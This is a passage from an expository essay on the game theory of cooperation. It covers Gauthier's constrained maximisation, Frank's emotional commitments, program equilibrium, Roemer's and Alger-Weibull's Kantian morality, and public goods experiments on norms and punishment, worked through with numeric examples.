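Gauthier's version, as Esmaeili gives it, sets T at 1 and S at 0 and calls the other two payoffs *u″* (cooperation) and *u′* (non-cooperation). His threshold is (1 − *u′*)/(*u″* − *u′*) + (1 − *r*)*u′*/(*r*(*u″* − *u′*)), which is the same condition. Dividing the standard payoffs by 5 gives *u″* = 0.6 and *u′* = 0.2, and the thresholds are again 2.5 and 6.5.

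Suppose constrained agents judge each stranger independently and are equally accurate about both types. Two of them cooperate only if both judge correctly, so at 80% accuracy *p* is 0.64, *q* is 0.2 and *p*/*q* is 3.2. For constraint to benefit them, they need accuracy of about 77% when half the population is constrained and about 88% when a tenth is. If *p*/*q* is 2 or less, they do no better than unconstrained agents, however common constraint is.

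Gauthier's simplified calculation slightly understates the benefit of constraint because it ignores cases in which one constrained agent misjudges another and cheats her by accident. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds these cases. With the standard payoffs, they help constrained agents on average, because the pair get 5 points between them instead of the 2 they would get by both defecting.

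### Conscience as a signal

In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that emotions such as guilt and sympathy work as commitments. Cheating is tempting because the gain comes now and any penalty comes later. Guilt comes at once, so it can hold back people who would otherwise give in. It also shows in a blush, a strained voice, or facial muscles that few people can move at will. These signs might let others recognize people who have a conscience and choose to deal with them.

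Signs of a conscience are useful only if they are hard to fake. A person with a real conscience will therefore also keep her word when nobody is looking and she would gain by cheating. She loses by those acts, but in Frank's account she gains more from being the kind of person who does them.

In *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993), Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested whether people can read each other in this way. Groups of three strangers talked for about half an hour. Each person then played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in private with each of the other two, and predicted what each of them would do. About 74% of choices were cooperative and 26% were defections. Predictions of cooperation were right 81% of the time, and predictions of defection were right 57% of the time. Chance alone would very rarely produce such accuracy.

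This is good evidence that people can do better than guess, but their accuracy falls short of what Gauthier's condition requires with the standard payoffs. The figures imply that players expected cooperation from about 89% of those who did cooperate and from about 60% of those who didn't. If constrained agents judged each other that well, *p* would be about 0.79 and *q* about 0.60, a ratio of 1.3. Constraint would leave an agent better off in that population only if cheating a cooperator brought less than about 3.3 points instead of 5. People who have known each other for months, or who can ask around, presumably judge better than strangers do after half an hour, but they are no longer in the anonymous one-shot case.

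Mimics are the main threat to Frank's account. Once people reward partners who look honest, anyone who can fake that look gets the reward and can still cheat. Perfect mimicry raises *q* to the rate at which people trust the honest, so *p*/*q* cannot exceed 1. Frank did not expect mimics to disappear. If an honest person can give up 0.2 points to inspect a partner and spot any cheat, and inspection saves her 1 point only when the partner is a cheat, then it is worth doing only if more than a fifth of the population cheats. Below that level, nobody inspects, and cheating spreads again because a cheat gets 5 points from an honest partner, while honest partners get only 3 from each other. Honest people and cheats can therefore coexist indefinitely.

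According to Esmaeili, Gauthier answered that people should cultivate their ability to detect insincerity, and that those who neglect it are the irrational ones. That is sensible, but better detection also gives people more reason to get better at faking sincerity. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) adds that each player's skill at detection must be common knowledge. If I don't know that you can see through me, your ability gives me no reason to become honest. The same article corrects an early version of Gauthier's argument, which treated any chance of making an agreement as enough to favour constraint. The chance has to be large enough to outweigh the losses from being cheated.

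### When players can read each other's decision rule

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a case without mimics in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Each player in a one-shot game submits a computer program, and each program can read the other's text before it moves. A player in the prisoner's dilemma could submit this one:

```
program MATCH(other):
    if the text of other is the text of MATCH:
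        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

If both players submit MATCH, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces a program that defects, and can get at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, even though the players meet only once and care only about themselves. Tennenholtz proved a result much like the folk theorem for these one-shot games, so many unequal outcomes can also be equilibria. Mutual defection can be one too, because no program does better against a program that always defects than defecting in return.

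A cheat cannot copy MATCH's text and still cheat, since the text determines the move. But MATCH also defects against a program that does the same thing with one line worded differently. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) avoids this by having programs act on behaviour instead of text. In one version, the program cooperates outright 5% of the time. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. Two such programs always cooperate, because the chain of simulations ends, after 20 steps on average, when one of them cooperates outright. A program that always defects averages only 1.2 points against it.

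The players must also be able to trust that the program they read is the one that will run. People cannot give this kind of proof about themselves, but software acting for them might be able to.

### Whether keeping the promise is itself rational

Gauthier held that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Parfit disagreed, citing a case from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to harm a man's children unless he opens a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer influence him, and the robber sees that threatening him is pointless. Taking the drug was rational, but what the man does under its influence is still irrational.

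Gauthier narrowed his claim in a 1994 article, "Assure and Threaten". *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Rationality* (MacIntosh 2013) summarizes the revised view. The aim of rational choice is still that one's life go as well as possible, but this aim determines the correct way to deliberate, and a person need not apply it directly to each act. On this view, it is never rational to carry out an intention if doing so leaves one's life worse than if one had never formed it, nor is it ever rational to form an intention that one can expect to fail this test.

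This test treats promises and failed threats differently. Suppose a neighbour will help with my harvest if I promise to help with hers afterwards. Her help is worth 3 to me, and I lose 1 by helping her. Keeping the promise leaves me 2 better off than if I had never made it, so keeping it passes the test, even though I would now gain more by going home early. Now suppose I threaten a lawsuit costing 5 to recover a debt of 3, and the debtor ignores me. Suing would leave me worse off than if I had never made the threat, so it fails the test. In the 1980s Gauthier had defended carrying out even a failed threat of nuclear retaliation, which the new test rules out.

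Someone on Parfit's side can still object that keeping my promise shouldn't be compared with never having made it, because once my harvest is in, I can only help or go home. Gauthier would reply that the neighbour wouldn't have helped someone who deliberates like that. They disagree about whether rationality is a standard for single acts or for ways of deciding. The neighbour cares only about what I will do, so my reward for being reliable doesn't depend on who is right. The answer could still matter to me, because a self-interested person who became convinced that keeping promises was irrational might stop keeping them.

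Sometimes a self-interested player has reason to cooperate because others may detect a plan to cheat before it is carried out. *Translucent Players* (2014) models players who believe that if they switch from their intended strategy, the others may notice and respond. Suppose my partner will cooperate unless she notices that I have changed my mind about cooperating. If I cooperate, I get 3. If I switch, I get 5 when she misses it and 1 when she notices, so I gain nothing on average by switching if she notices at least half the time. Cooperation is then the ordinary self-interested choice, and no moral constraint is involved. This reasoning doesn't apply to the Foole, because the other party has already kept their side of the agreement.

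### Exploiting people who always cooperate

Self-interest may favour a less generous disposition than the one Gauthier defends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the prisoner's dilemma describes reciprocal cooperation, a strategy that the philosopher Peter Danielson favours. A reciprocal cooperator cooperates only if the other player would answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. The table shows what each type in the left column scores against each type along the top, assuming that all players can read each other's dispositions and that those who would reciprocate manage to do so.

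| | Always cooperates | Always defects | Constrained maximiser | Reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Always defects** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Constrained maximiser** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The reciprocal cooperator does at least as well as the constrained maximiser against every type, and does better against unconditional cooperators, from whom she gets 5 because they would cooperate whatever she did. A selfish person choosing a disposition from this table would choose hers. Few people would call it the more moral of the two, since she exploits only those who won't retaliate. Her advantage would shrink if constrained maximisers refused to deal with anyone who exploits unconditional cooperators, but that rule is stricter than Gauthier's, and a self-interested person would need a reason to adopt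 it.

Steven Kuhn, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, notes that the ordinary one-shot game rules out conditional strategies of this kind, though they may fit some real situations better. So Gauthier and Danielson have changed what players can know and respond to, rather than shown that cooperation is rational in the original dilemma. Conditional cooperation can also be circular. If two constrained maximisers are each ready to cooperate provided the other will, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection satisfy their rules. MATCH avoids this by comparing texts, but people would need another way to settle on one outcome, such as an explicit agreement.

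### Choosing a disposition when others are choosing too

Gauthier's condition treats *r* as given, even though other people are also choosing their dispositions. Franssen argues that Gauthier's reasoning fits only a single agent who enters a population of simple rule-followers. He finds that when two rational agents confront each other, both will choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions.

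The standard payoffs show part of the difficulty. Suppose *p* is 0.8, *q* is 0.2, and two people each choose a disposition before they meet. Their expected scores are as follows, with the row player's first.

| | Other is constrained | Other is straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| **Constrained** | 2.6, 2.6 | 0.8, 1.8 |
| **Straightforward** | 1.8, 0.8 | 1, 1 |

Constraint is now the better choice if the other person is also constrained, but not otherwise, so this is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a game like this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can bring down a stag together or each catch a hare alone. Both do best by hunting the stag together, but a hunter who expects the other not to turn up does better to catch a hare. In the example, constraint is worth choosing if there is more than a one in five chance that the other person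 is constrained. A selfish person therefore has good reason to become honest if they grow up among honest people, and good reason not to if they grow up among cheats.

According to Uzan-Milofsky, Gauthier stopped defending his 1986 theory in detail in 1993 and came to think that a theory of cooperation should start from an assurance game (also called a stag hunt) rather than the prisoner's dilemma.

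The argument also doesn't explain how anyone acquires the disposition. Uzan-Milofsky doubts that calculation alone can make a person internalise a rule, since someone who follows a rule out of self-interest will notice when breaking it would serve them better. Chiotis (2012), in *Morals by Convention*, raises a similar objection and proposes that repeated dealings give rise to social conventions, which support constrained behaviour and spread information about who can be trusted. This account is more realistic than one in which people choose their character in advance. But because it depends on repeated dealings, it gives little help with an isolated meeting between strangers, the case that made Gauthier's argument distinctive.

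### Gauthier's later theory

In a 2013 article, Gauthier offered a different account of what acting rationally is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, an entry on theories that ground morality in agreement, explains that he now described rational agents as Pareto-optimisers. They leave no benefits from cooperation unclaimed, and they have no new motive beyond self-interest.

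He chooses among efficient outcomes by comparing what proportion of their possible gain from cooperation each person receives. He picks the outcome in which the smallest proportion is as large as possible. Suppose Ann could get anywhere from 10 to 30 from a joint project, and Ben anywhere from 10 to 60.

| Plan | Ann gets | Ben gets | Ann's share of her possible gain | Ben's share of his possible gain |
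|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 30 | 75% | 40% |
| Second | 20 | 40 | 50% | 60% |
| Third | 15 | 50 | 25% | 80% |

They should choose the second plan, since neither gets less than 50%. In 1986 Gauthier had told bargainers to make the largest concession as small as possible, where a person's concession is the share of their possible gain that they give up. That rule also leads to the second plan. The bigger change is that he no longer needs to show that a maximiser would choose to stop maximising.

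This also gives the Foole an easy reply. He can agree that Pareto-optimisers do well together and ask why he should be one when he could cheat one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Michael Moehler's objection that the 1986 theory already moralised practical reason by introducing constrained maximisation. Uzan-Milofsky likewise argues that Gauthier's idea of full rationality contains the impartiality it is supposed to produce. The 2013 version seems more open to this charge than the original, because in 1986 the Foole at least had a payoff calculation to answer.

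### People with nothing to offer

Even if the argument succeeds, Gauthier's theory gives me reason to constrain myself only towards people whose cooperation benefits me. If a person can do nothing for me, R is no greater than P, so cooperating brings no gain to offset the temptation to take advantage of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names severely disabled people, the global poor and animals among those such a theory threatens to leave outside justice. It also discusses Nicholas Southwood's related objection that the theory gives the wrong reason for decency. On that theory, someone who wronged another person would have reason to be annoyed at his own irrationality but not to feel guilty.

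Gauthier limited how people may treat each other before they bargain, using a rule he adapted from John Locke. As Lehning (1990) explains in *Right Constraints?*, I may not make others worse off than they would have been in my absence, unless I must do so to avoid becoming worse off myself. Holding a stranger's head under water breaks this rule, but walking past while he drowns doesn't, because he would have drowned without me. The rule doesn't oblige anyone to help, but it stops people from bringing the proceeds of past coercion into the bargain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, differences in natural talent could bring domination back even if everyone followed the rule.

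Defenders have tried to include more people. Lawrence Becker argued in 2005 that most disabled people can contribute if others make reasonable accommodation, so it is in everyone's interest to include them, and that a mutual insurance scheme could care for the rest. Such a scheme works well for people who don't know whether they will need care. If one person in a hundred needs care costing $50,000 a year, an equal premium is $500. But Gauthier's bargainers know their own condition, and someone whose risk is one in a thousand has no selfish reason to pay $500 for cover worth $50 to him on average.

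Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis proposed in the same year that people who depend on others' care contribute by trusting their carers. This helps to build a climate of trust, which lowers the cost of enforcing agreements for everybody. Their argument extends protection to some people who can produce nothing else of value. But it still makes that protection depend on the usefulness of their trust, and it offers little to someone too impaired to trust.

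Animals are harder to include. Andrew Cohen suggested that agreements between people could protect animals. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Bob will make a contract with Jane only if she grants moral standing to his dog, Rosko. If she agrees, she owes duties to Rosko as well as to Bob. Julia Tanner replied that this protection depends on what the contractors happen to care about. They may protect only certain kinds of animal, and only while doing so doesn't conflict with their own interests.

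## Choosing as if everyone would choose the same way

Gauthier's constrained maximiser has to judge her partner before she decides what to do. An older moral rule, to do what you would want everyone in your position to do, needs no such judgement. Immanuel Kant's version was to act only on a maxim you could will to be a universal law, so economists who model the rule mathematically call it Kantian. In the prisoner's dilemma, a person who follows it compares only mutual cooperation with mutual defection, so she cooperates.

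### Four fishers

Four people fish the same lake. The more they fish in total, the less each unit of effort catches. If their total effort is *E*, a fisher whose own effort is *e* earns

*e* × (100 − *E*).

A selfish fisher takes the others' efforts as given and chooses the effort that earns her the most. In the only Nash equilibrium, each puts in 20 and earns 400. In *How We Cooperate*, the economist John Roemer (2019) instead describes cooperators who take the actions they would like others to take. If all four put in the same effort *e*, each earns *e* × (100 − 4*e*), which reaches its maximum of 625 when *e* is 12.5.

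| | One fisher's effort | She earns | Effort of each other fisher | Each of them earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four are selfish | 20 | 400 | 20 | 400 |
| All four follow the rule | 12.5 | 625 | 12.5 | 625 |
| She alone is selfish | 31.25 | 977 | 12.5 | 391 |
| She alone follows the rule | 12.5 | 273 | 21.9 | 479 |

The fishery example therefore supports the collective claim but not the individual one. A lone deviator earns about 977 and leaves the other three with slightly less than if all four had been selfish. Someone who is the only one following the rule does much worse than that, because the selfish fishers respond to her restraint by fishing more.

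Roemer calls an outcome a simple Kantian equilibrium if everyone does the same thing and nobody would prefer that everyone did something else. He shows that such an outcome is Pareto-efficient in any game where each player's payoff always falls, or always rises, as the others do more. In the fishery, suppose some other set of efforts gave everyone at least 625. If the others cut back to the level of whoever fishes least, she would earn at least as much as before. But all four would then be fishing equally, and no equal level earns each of them more than 625. So she can earn 625 only if everyone was already at 12.5, which contradicts the assumption that the efforts were different.

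Fishers with different boats and skills may not want to put in the same effort. A set of efforts passes Roemer's more general test if no fisher would want to scale everyone's effort up or down by the same factor. At 20 each, all four would choose a factor of 0.625, which takes them to 12.5 each. But passing the test can make a group efficient without making it fair, because in this lake any division of a total effort of 50 passes. One fisher could put in 35 and earn 1,750 while the others put in 5 each and earn 250 each, which leaves those three worse off than in the selfish equilibrium.

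If the fishers were firms choosing how much to produce, and the price were 100 minus their total output, the same restraint would make them a cartel.

### How the rule differs from altruism and from a false belief

An altruist who cares about the others' earnings as much as her own wants to maximize the group's total earnings, *E* × (100 − *E*). These are largest when total effort is 50, so four such altruists could also end up at 12.5 each. Roemer argues that cooperation doesn't need altruism, and that adding altruism may not change the outcome. His cooperators have ordinary preferences and differ from other players only in how they choose.

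The two motives lead to different choices when others overfish. If the other three put in 20 each, total effort is already 60, and an altruist stays ashore because any effort she added would reduce their earnings by more than it raised hers. Someone who follows the universalising rule still puts in 12.5, because her choice doesn't depend on what the others do.

The rule also doesn't require her to believe that her choice causes theirs. A person who thinks "if I hold back, they will too" may be a selfish maximiser with a false belief. Suppose he and the universaliser each learn that the other three have already fished, at 20 each. The believer no longer has a reason to hold back, so he puts in 20 and earns 400. The universaliser still puts in 12.5, knowing that she will earn only 344. The fishers' choices are not linked, unlike the moves of the two copies of the program MATCH, each of which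 could read the other.

### Giving morality a weight

Few people would stick to 12.5 among three overfishers. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, describe people for whom the universalising rule competes with self-interest. In a two-player game, such a person maximises

(1 − *k*) × (her actual payoff) + *k* × (her payoff if the other acted as she does).

The weight *k* is her degree of morality. At 0 she is selfish, and at 1 she considers only what would happen if both acted alike. The formula is explicit enough to fine-tune a language model on, as Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) did in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*.

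Suppose she plays the standard prisoner's dilemma and expects a share *y* of possible partners to cooperate. Her actual payoff from cooperating is 3*y* on average, and from defecting it is 5*y* + (1 − *y*), or 1 + 4*y*. If both acted alike, the payoffs would be 3 and 1. Cooperating is therefore at least as good if

3*y*(1 − *k*) + 3*k* ≥ (1 + 4*y*)(1 − *k*) + *k*,

which simplifies to *k* ≥ (1 + *y*)/(3 + *y*).

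She needs a *k* of at least 1/3 to cooperate if she expects nobody else to, 3/7 if she expects half to, and 1/2 if she expects everyone to. The threshold rises because defecting gains her 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. Someone with a *k* of 0.4 therefore cooperates only if she expects no more than a third of others to, unlike a conditional cooperator, who cooperates only if she expects enough others to.

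The thresholds change if players can randomise, because a moral player then asks what would happen if both cooperated with the same probability. With the standard payoffs, she always defects if *k* is at most 1/4 and always cooperates if it is at least 2/3. For values in between, two equally moral players cooperate with probability (4*k* − 1)/(1 + *k*). When *k* is 1/2, they cooperate two-thirds of the time and average 2.56 points each, compared with 1 for a selfish pair and 3 for a fully moral pair.

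Acting alike is harder to define when people have different roles. Alger and Weibull solve this by having each person choose a plan for every role before learning which one she will get. In *Morality*, they (2016) apply this to the trust game, in which an investor may send money to a trustee, the money triples on the way, and the trustee decides how much to return. Suppose the investor starts with $10. If both players are selfish, the investor sends nothing and the trustee gets nothing. If both are fully moral, the investor sends everything and the trustee returns half of the $30, which leaves each with $15. At lower values of *k* the trustee returns less, and eventually less than the investor sent. A moral investor still invests at a loss until *k* falls below a certain point.

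In larger groups, a person with degree of morality *k* acts as if each other member would copy her with probability *k*. In the four-player public goods game, she values a token she contributes at 0.4 × (1 + 3*k*) tokens, so she contributes if *k* is at least 1/2.

Morality matters more as groups grow. Alger and Weibull analyze a public good that benefits each member by the square root of total contributions and costs each member the square of their own contribution. In a group of a thousand, selfish people contribute 1% of what would be best for all, while people with a *k* of just 0.1 contribute about 22%. Whether altruism fades in large groups depends on the game and the kind of altruism. The 2016 essay claims that it does, but in a 2017 article Alger and Weibull find that altruists who put the same weight on every other person's payoff contribute exactly as much to this public good as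 moralists do.

### When evolution favours moral preferences

Alger and Weibull derived this formula by asking which preferences would last in a population where types that earn more become more common, through inheritance or imitation. They found that the answer depends on assortment, the tendency of like types to meet more often than they would by chance. Their index of assortment, here *a*, is the chance that a member of a very rare type meets another of the same type. It is 0 if people in a large population meet at random. For siblings it is 1/2, because if one child has inherited a rare trait from a parent, a brother or sister has an even chance of having it too.

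The main result is that the stable degree of morality equals the index of assortment. When a few newcomers enter a settled population, a newcomer's average payoff is

(1 − *a*) × (payoff against a resident) + *a* × (payoff against another newcomer).

This is the moral person's formula with *a* in place of *k*. Residents whose *k* equals *a* already choose the action that maximizes it, so a newcomer earns the same by copying them and less by acting differently.

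In the standard prisoner's dilemma, if all residents defect, they earn 1 each. Rare cooperators get 3 from each other and nothing from residents, an average of 3*a*, so they spread if *a* is above 1/3. If all residents cooperate, they earn 3 each. Rare defectors then average 5 − 4*a*, so they spread if *a* is below 1/2. The calculation for *k* gave the same two thresholds.

Under random matching, *a* is 0 and selfishness wins. A rare cooperator almost always meets a defector, who can't recognize her as a cooperator. She gets 0 while the residents get 1. Alger and Weibull's essay says earlier economists had shown that selfishness prevails when the population is very large, people's aims are hidden, and any two people are equally likely to meet. The 2013 theorem keeps the first two conditions and drops the third. People tend to deal with others who live nearby or share their language, religion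 or schooling, and they tend to pick up their values from the same people. Both tendencies raise *a*. The model has no competition between groups, so the argument doesn't rely on moral groups outcompeting selfish ones.

The theorem also assumes that people meet in pairs, cannot choose or leave their partners, and act on correct beliefs about how common each type is. Residents must have a single best reply to one another. Under these assumptions, moral preferences are stable against rare newcomers who would act differently. If moral and selfish people would act alike, selection favors neither. With the standard payoffs, everyone with a *k* of up to 1/4 always defects, so at an assortment of 0.1, selfish people would do no worse than moral ones.

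In Gauthier's and Frank's arguments, moral people gain because others recognise them. Here they gain without being recognised, because they disproportionately meet each other. This favours moral people as a type, but not each individual. If *a* is 0.6 and everybody cooperates, a rare line of defectors averages 2.6, less than the cooperators' 3, because defectors often meet other defectors. But a single cooperator who turned selfish would keep the same cooperative neighbours and get 5 from each. So the theorem may explain why there are moral people, but it doesn't give any of them a selfish reason to stay moral.

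### Estimates of *k* in people

This kind of morality is hard to distinguish from kindness or a taste for equality because all three can make people cooperate. Van Leeuwen and Alger (2023), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, had 136 people at Tilburg University in the Netherlands make decisions in 18 games, six each of three kinds: prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moves first, trust games, and games in which one player proposes how to divide money. Each participant chose for both roles and estimated what others would do. Without these estimates, a selfish person who overestimates how many others think as she does could look moral.

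A pair of trust games illustrates the method. If the first player doesn't invest, each player gets 30. If she invests and the second player keeps everything, she gets 10 and the second player gets 90. If the second player gives back, each gets 50 in one game and 70 in the other. A first player who is sure that the second will keep everything has no selfish, altruistic or egalitarian reason to care whether giving back would yield 50 or 70 each, because she doesn't expect it to happen. A moral person who would give back herself does care, because she imagines both players following her plan. If she has no other social preference, she invests when *k* is at least 1/3 in the first game and at least 1/5 in the second.

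Estimates of *k* had a median of 0.10 and a mean of 0.13, and ranged from −0.16 to 0.72. These figures exclude 24 people whose choices the model could describe only with extreme values. When van Leeuwen and Alger sorted people into two or three types, every type combined some Kantian morality with a dislike of being behind, being ahead, or both. Including *k* substantially improved the model's fit.

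This is reasonable evidence that the motive exists, at least among people in one Dutch laboratory. But a *k* of 0.10 is well below the level needed for cooperation in the standard one-shot game, with or without randomising. For the typical person in the study, this kind of morality could tip a decision that other motives had made close, but could seldom produce cooperation by itself.

### When caring about others leaves people worse off

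Basu's Samaritan showed that concern for a bystander can harm the bystander. Players' concern for each other can also harm the players themselves. *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists* (Alger and Weibull, 2017) describes two models from 1988 in which altruism has this effect.

In the first, by Assar Lindbeck and Weibull, relatives save too little for old age because they expect to help one another. Suppose $100 saved today will be worth $150 at retirement, and a woman knows her brother will give her $60 if she retires with nothing. If she spends the $100 and accepts his help, she gets $160 in total, so she doesn't save. She gains $10 and he loses $60. When relatives all rely on each other like this, everyone would be better off if they could commit not to help, but loving relatives find it hard to make anyone believe they would refuse.

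The second model, by Douglas Bernheim and Oded Stark, is about repeated dealings. Two people each own a different good, and both would like some of each. They can sustain an equal exchange by threatening to stop cooperating permanently if either keeps too much. When a selfish pair stop cooperating, each keeps nearly all of their own good, which leaves both badly off. Altruists would still share a little, so they have less to fear from the threat and find it harder to sustain cooperation. In Alger and Weibull's version, a selfish pair can sustain equal sharing if δ, the weight they give the future, is at least about 0.25. If each gives the other's payoff a weight of 1/9, the minimum under their formula rises to about 0.33.

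The problem is starker in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Let *w* be the weight an altruist gives to her partner's payoff. She values mutual defection at 1 + *w* and being cheated at 5*w*. If *w* is above 1/4, she would rather be cheated than defect in return, so her threat to retaliate is not credible. If *w* is at least 2/3, she has no wish to cheat. Between those values, a pair of altruists cannot sustain cooperation by grim trigger, however likely they are to meet again. Weaker altruism helps, since at a *w* of 0.2 the minimum δ falls from 0.5 to about 0.37.

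Moralists with a *k* between 1/3 and 1/2 face the same problem. Alger and Weibull write that moralists escape it with payoffs like these, but the formulas in the same article imply otherwise.

Grim trigger is part of the problem. Two altruists with a *w* of 0.5 could instead agree that anyone who cheats must cooperate from then on while the other defects. The cheat would go along with this because being cheated is worth 2.5 to her and mutual defection only 1.5. The victim would be willing to defect because cheating her is worth 5 to him and mutual cooperation 4.5. A cheat then gets 5 once and 2.5 in every later round, compared with 4.5 a round for cooperating throughout, so cooperation can last if δ is at least 0.2. A selfish pair needs a δ of at least 0.5. Altruists therefore don't have to do worse in repeated dealings, but they need a penalty they would be willing to impose.

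Morality can move a group out of a bad convention when altruism can't. Suppose each person who uses convention A gets 4 points for every other person who uses it, and each person who uses convention B gets 1 point for every other person who uses that. Everyone currently uses B. An altruist won't switch alone, because she would lose her own points and the others would lose some of theirs. A moralist with a *k* above 1/4 will switch even if nobody else does. People with a *k* of 0.1 follow once about 13% of the others have switched, and selfish people follow at 20%, so a minority of moralists can move the whole group to A.

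People who choose as if everyone would choose the same way only do damage if there are too few of them. In a group with one such moralist and ten selfish people, the moralist switches and nobody follows. She gets nothing instead of 10 points, and each of the others gets 9 instead of 10.

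## Norms and punishment in experiments with people

Acting as if everyone would copy you leaves you worse off when they don't. Most people are more cautious and follow many rules only while they expect others to follow them too. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri made this condition central to her definition of a social norm.

### What a norm is

Bicchieri and Sontuoso explain in *Game theoretic accounts of norms* that, on Bicchieri's account, people prefer to follow a social norm if they believe both that others will follow it (an empirical expectation) and that others think people ought to follow it (a normative expectation). I wait my turn for a bus because I see other people waiting and expect them to object if I push in. If everyone rushes for the door, I rush too. Driving on the right needs only the empirical expectation, since I would do it even if nobody cared how I drove. Someone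 who finds a wallet on an empty street and returns it because it belongs to another person needs neither expectation.

A norm of this kind changes the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a player who breaks it loses 3 points to guilt or disapproval, but only if she expects her partner to keep it. Cheating a cooperator is then worth 2 points to her instead of 5, less than the 3 she gets by cooperating. If her partner defects, she still does better by defecting. The game has become a stag hunt, so cooperation depends on what the players expect of each other.

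Trust games give some evidence that people internalise norms and keep them when nobody is watching. Most people in these games send money to an anonymous stranger, and many of the strangers send some back. Fehr and Gächter (1998) point out that people also reciprocated in experiments where the experimenter could see only the totals, not what any individual had done, so fear of being found out can't explain it. But an internalised norm can be conditional. Someone who would feel guilty about cheating on her taxes in an honest country might feel much less guilty where she thinks everybody cheats.

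### Why contributions decline

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had groups of four play the standard public goods game for ten rounds. Some groups kept the same members throughout, while the computer reshuffled the others after every round. In the last round, between 53% and 75% of people gave nothing, depending on the condition, and the rest gave little.

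In a 2001 experiment, Urs Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr asked each player how much he or she would give for every possible average contribution by the others. About half were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more, and about 30% gave nothing whatever the others did. Many of the conditional cooperators also gave somewhat less than the others' average. These results suggested that contributions decline for some reason other than initially confused players gradually learning that free riding pays. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, conclude that the wish to give a little less than others drives the decline.

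A simple rule is enough to make contributions decline. If four people each start by giving 12 tokens and then give 90% of what the others averaged in the previous round, they will be giving about 4.6 tokens each by the tenth round. If one of the four never gives anything, the other three will be giving almost nothing by then, because each of them bases their giving on an average that includes a zero. The three have not become more selfish, but in an ordinary public goods game they can respond to a free rider only by giving less.

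### Paying to punish free riders

In Fehr and Gächter's other condition, players could punish specific individuals. After each round, they saw what each of the others had given and could pay to assign punishment points to any of them. Each point took away 10% of the recipient's earnings for that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30.

Suppose one player keeps everything while the other three give all 20 tokens, so that he earns 44. If each of the three spends 1 token on one punishment point, he loses 13.2 tokens, more than the 12 he gained by free riding. If only two of them punish him, he loses 8.8 and still comes out ahead. Punishment is therefore a public good too, and each of the three would rather leave it to the others. Since everyone knew which round was the last, the usual backward reasoning implies that self-interested players would never punish.

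People punished anyway, and they punished more heavily the further someone's contribution fell below the others'. Average contributions remained between 50% and 95% of the endowment. In the groups that stayed together, 82.5% of people gave all 20 tokens in the final round. In a 2002 experiment, Fehr and Gächter made sure that no two people met twice, and punishment still raised contributions, although punishers could not benefit when the people they had punished gave more.

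Fehr and Gächter found that free riding made cooperators angry, and they argue that this anger makes the threat of punishment believable. In tit for tat, a selfish player would often prefer not to carry out the threat to retaliate, but an angry player may do so without considering the future. Frank similarly argued that guilt makes promises believable.

Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006) let people choose between a group with sanctions and a group without them at the start of each of 30 rounds. Only about a third chose sanctions at first. Contributions then fell towards zero in the group without sanctions and rose almost to the maximum in the other. By the end, more than nine in ten people were in the group with sanctions, probably because they could see that its members were earning more. Most of those who switched soon contributed fully. Many also began to punish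 free riders, which cost little by then because few free riders were left.

### Whether punishment leaves people better off

Punishment can raise contributions without leaving anyone better off, because it takes money from both the punisher and the target. In many later experiments, each punishment point costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3, so the group loses 4. A contributed token adds only 0.6 to the group's total, so each point must raise contributions by nearly 7 tokens for the group to break even. A punished free rider may take several rounds to contribute that much more.

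The length of the game therefore matters. In 2008, Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton compared games of 10 and 50 rounds. In the short games, the costs of punishment used up the gains. In the long games, people who could punish earned more than people who could not, because contributions stayed high and few people needed punishing. Parfit similarly observed that fines cost little to maintain when the threat of them works.

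People who punish others may still lose by it. In "Winners don't punish", also from 2008, Anna Dreber and colleagues added costly punishment to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. People cooperated more when they could punish, but they did not earn more on average, and those who earned the most punished the least. Part of this correlation may be due to bad luck, because someone paired with defectors earns less and has more reason to punish. But it also fits the structure of the game, because when punishment works, most of the benefit goes to people other than the punisher.

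Most experiments of this kind change one feature at a time, so it is hard to tell how far their results apply in other settings. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 features together, including group size, the number of rounds and whether players could talk. They recruited 7,100 people online and compared otherwise identical games with and without punishment. They measured earnings on a scale where 0 is what players earn if nobody contributes and 1 is what they earn if everyone contributes everything.

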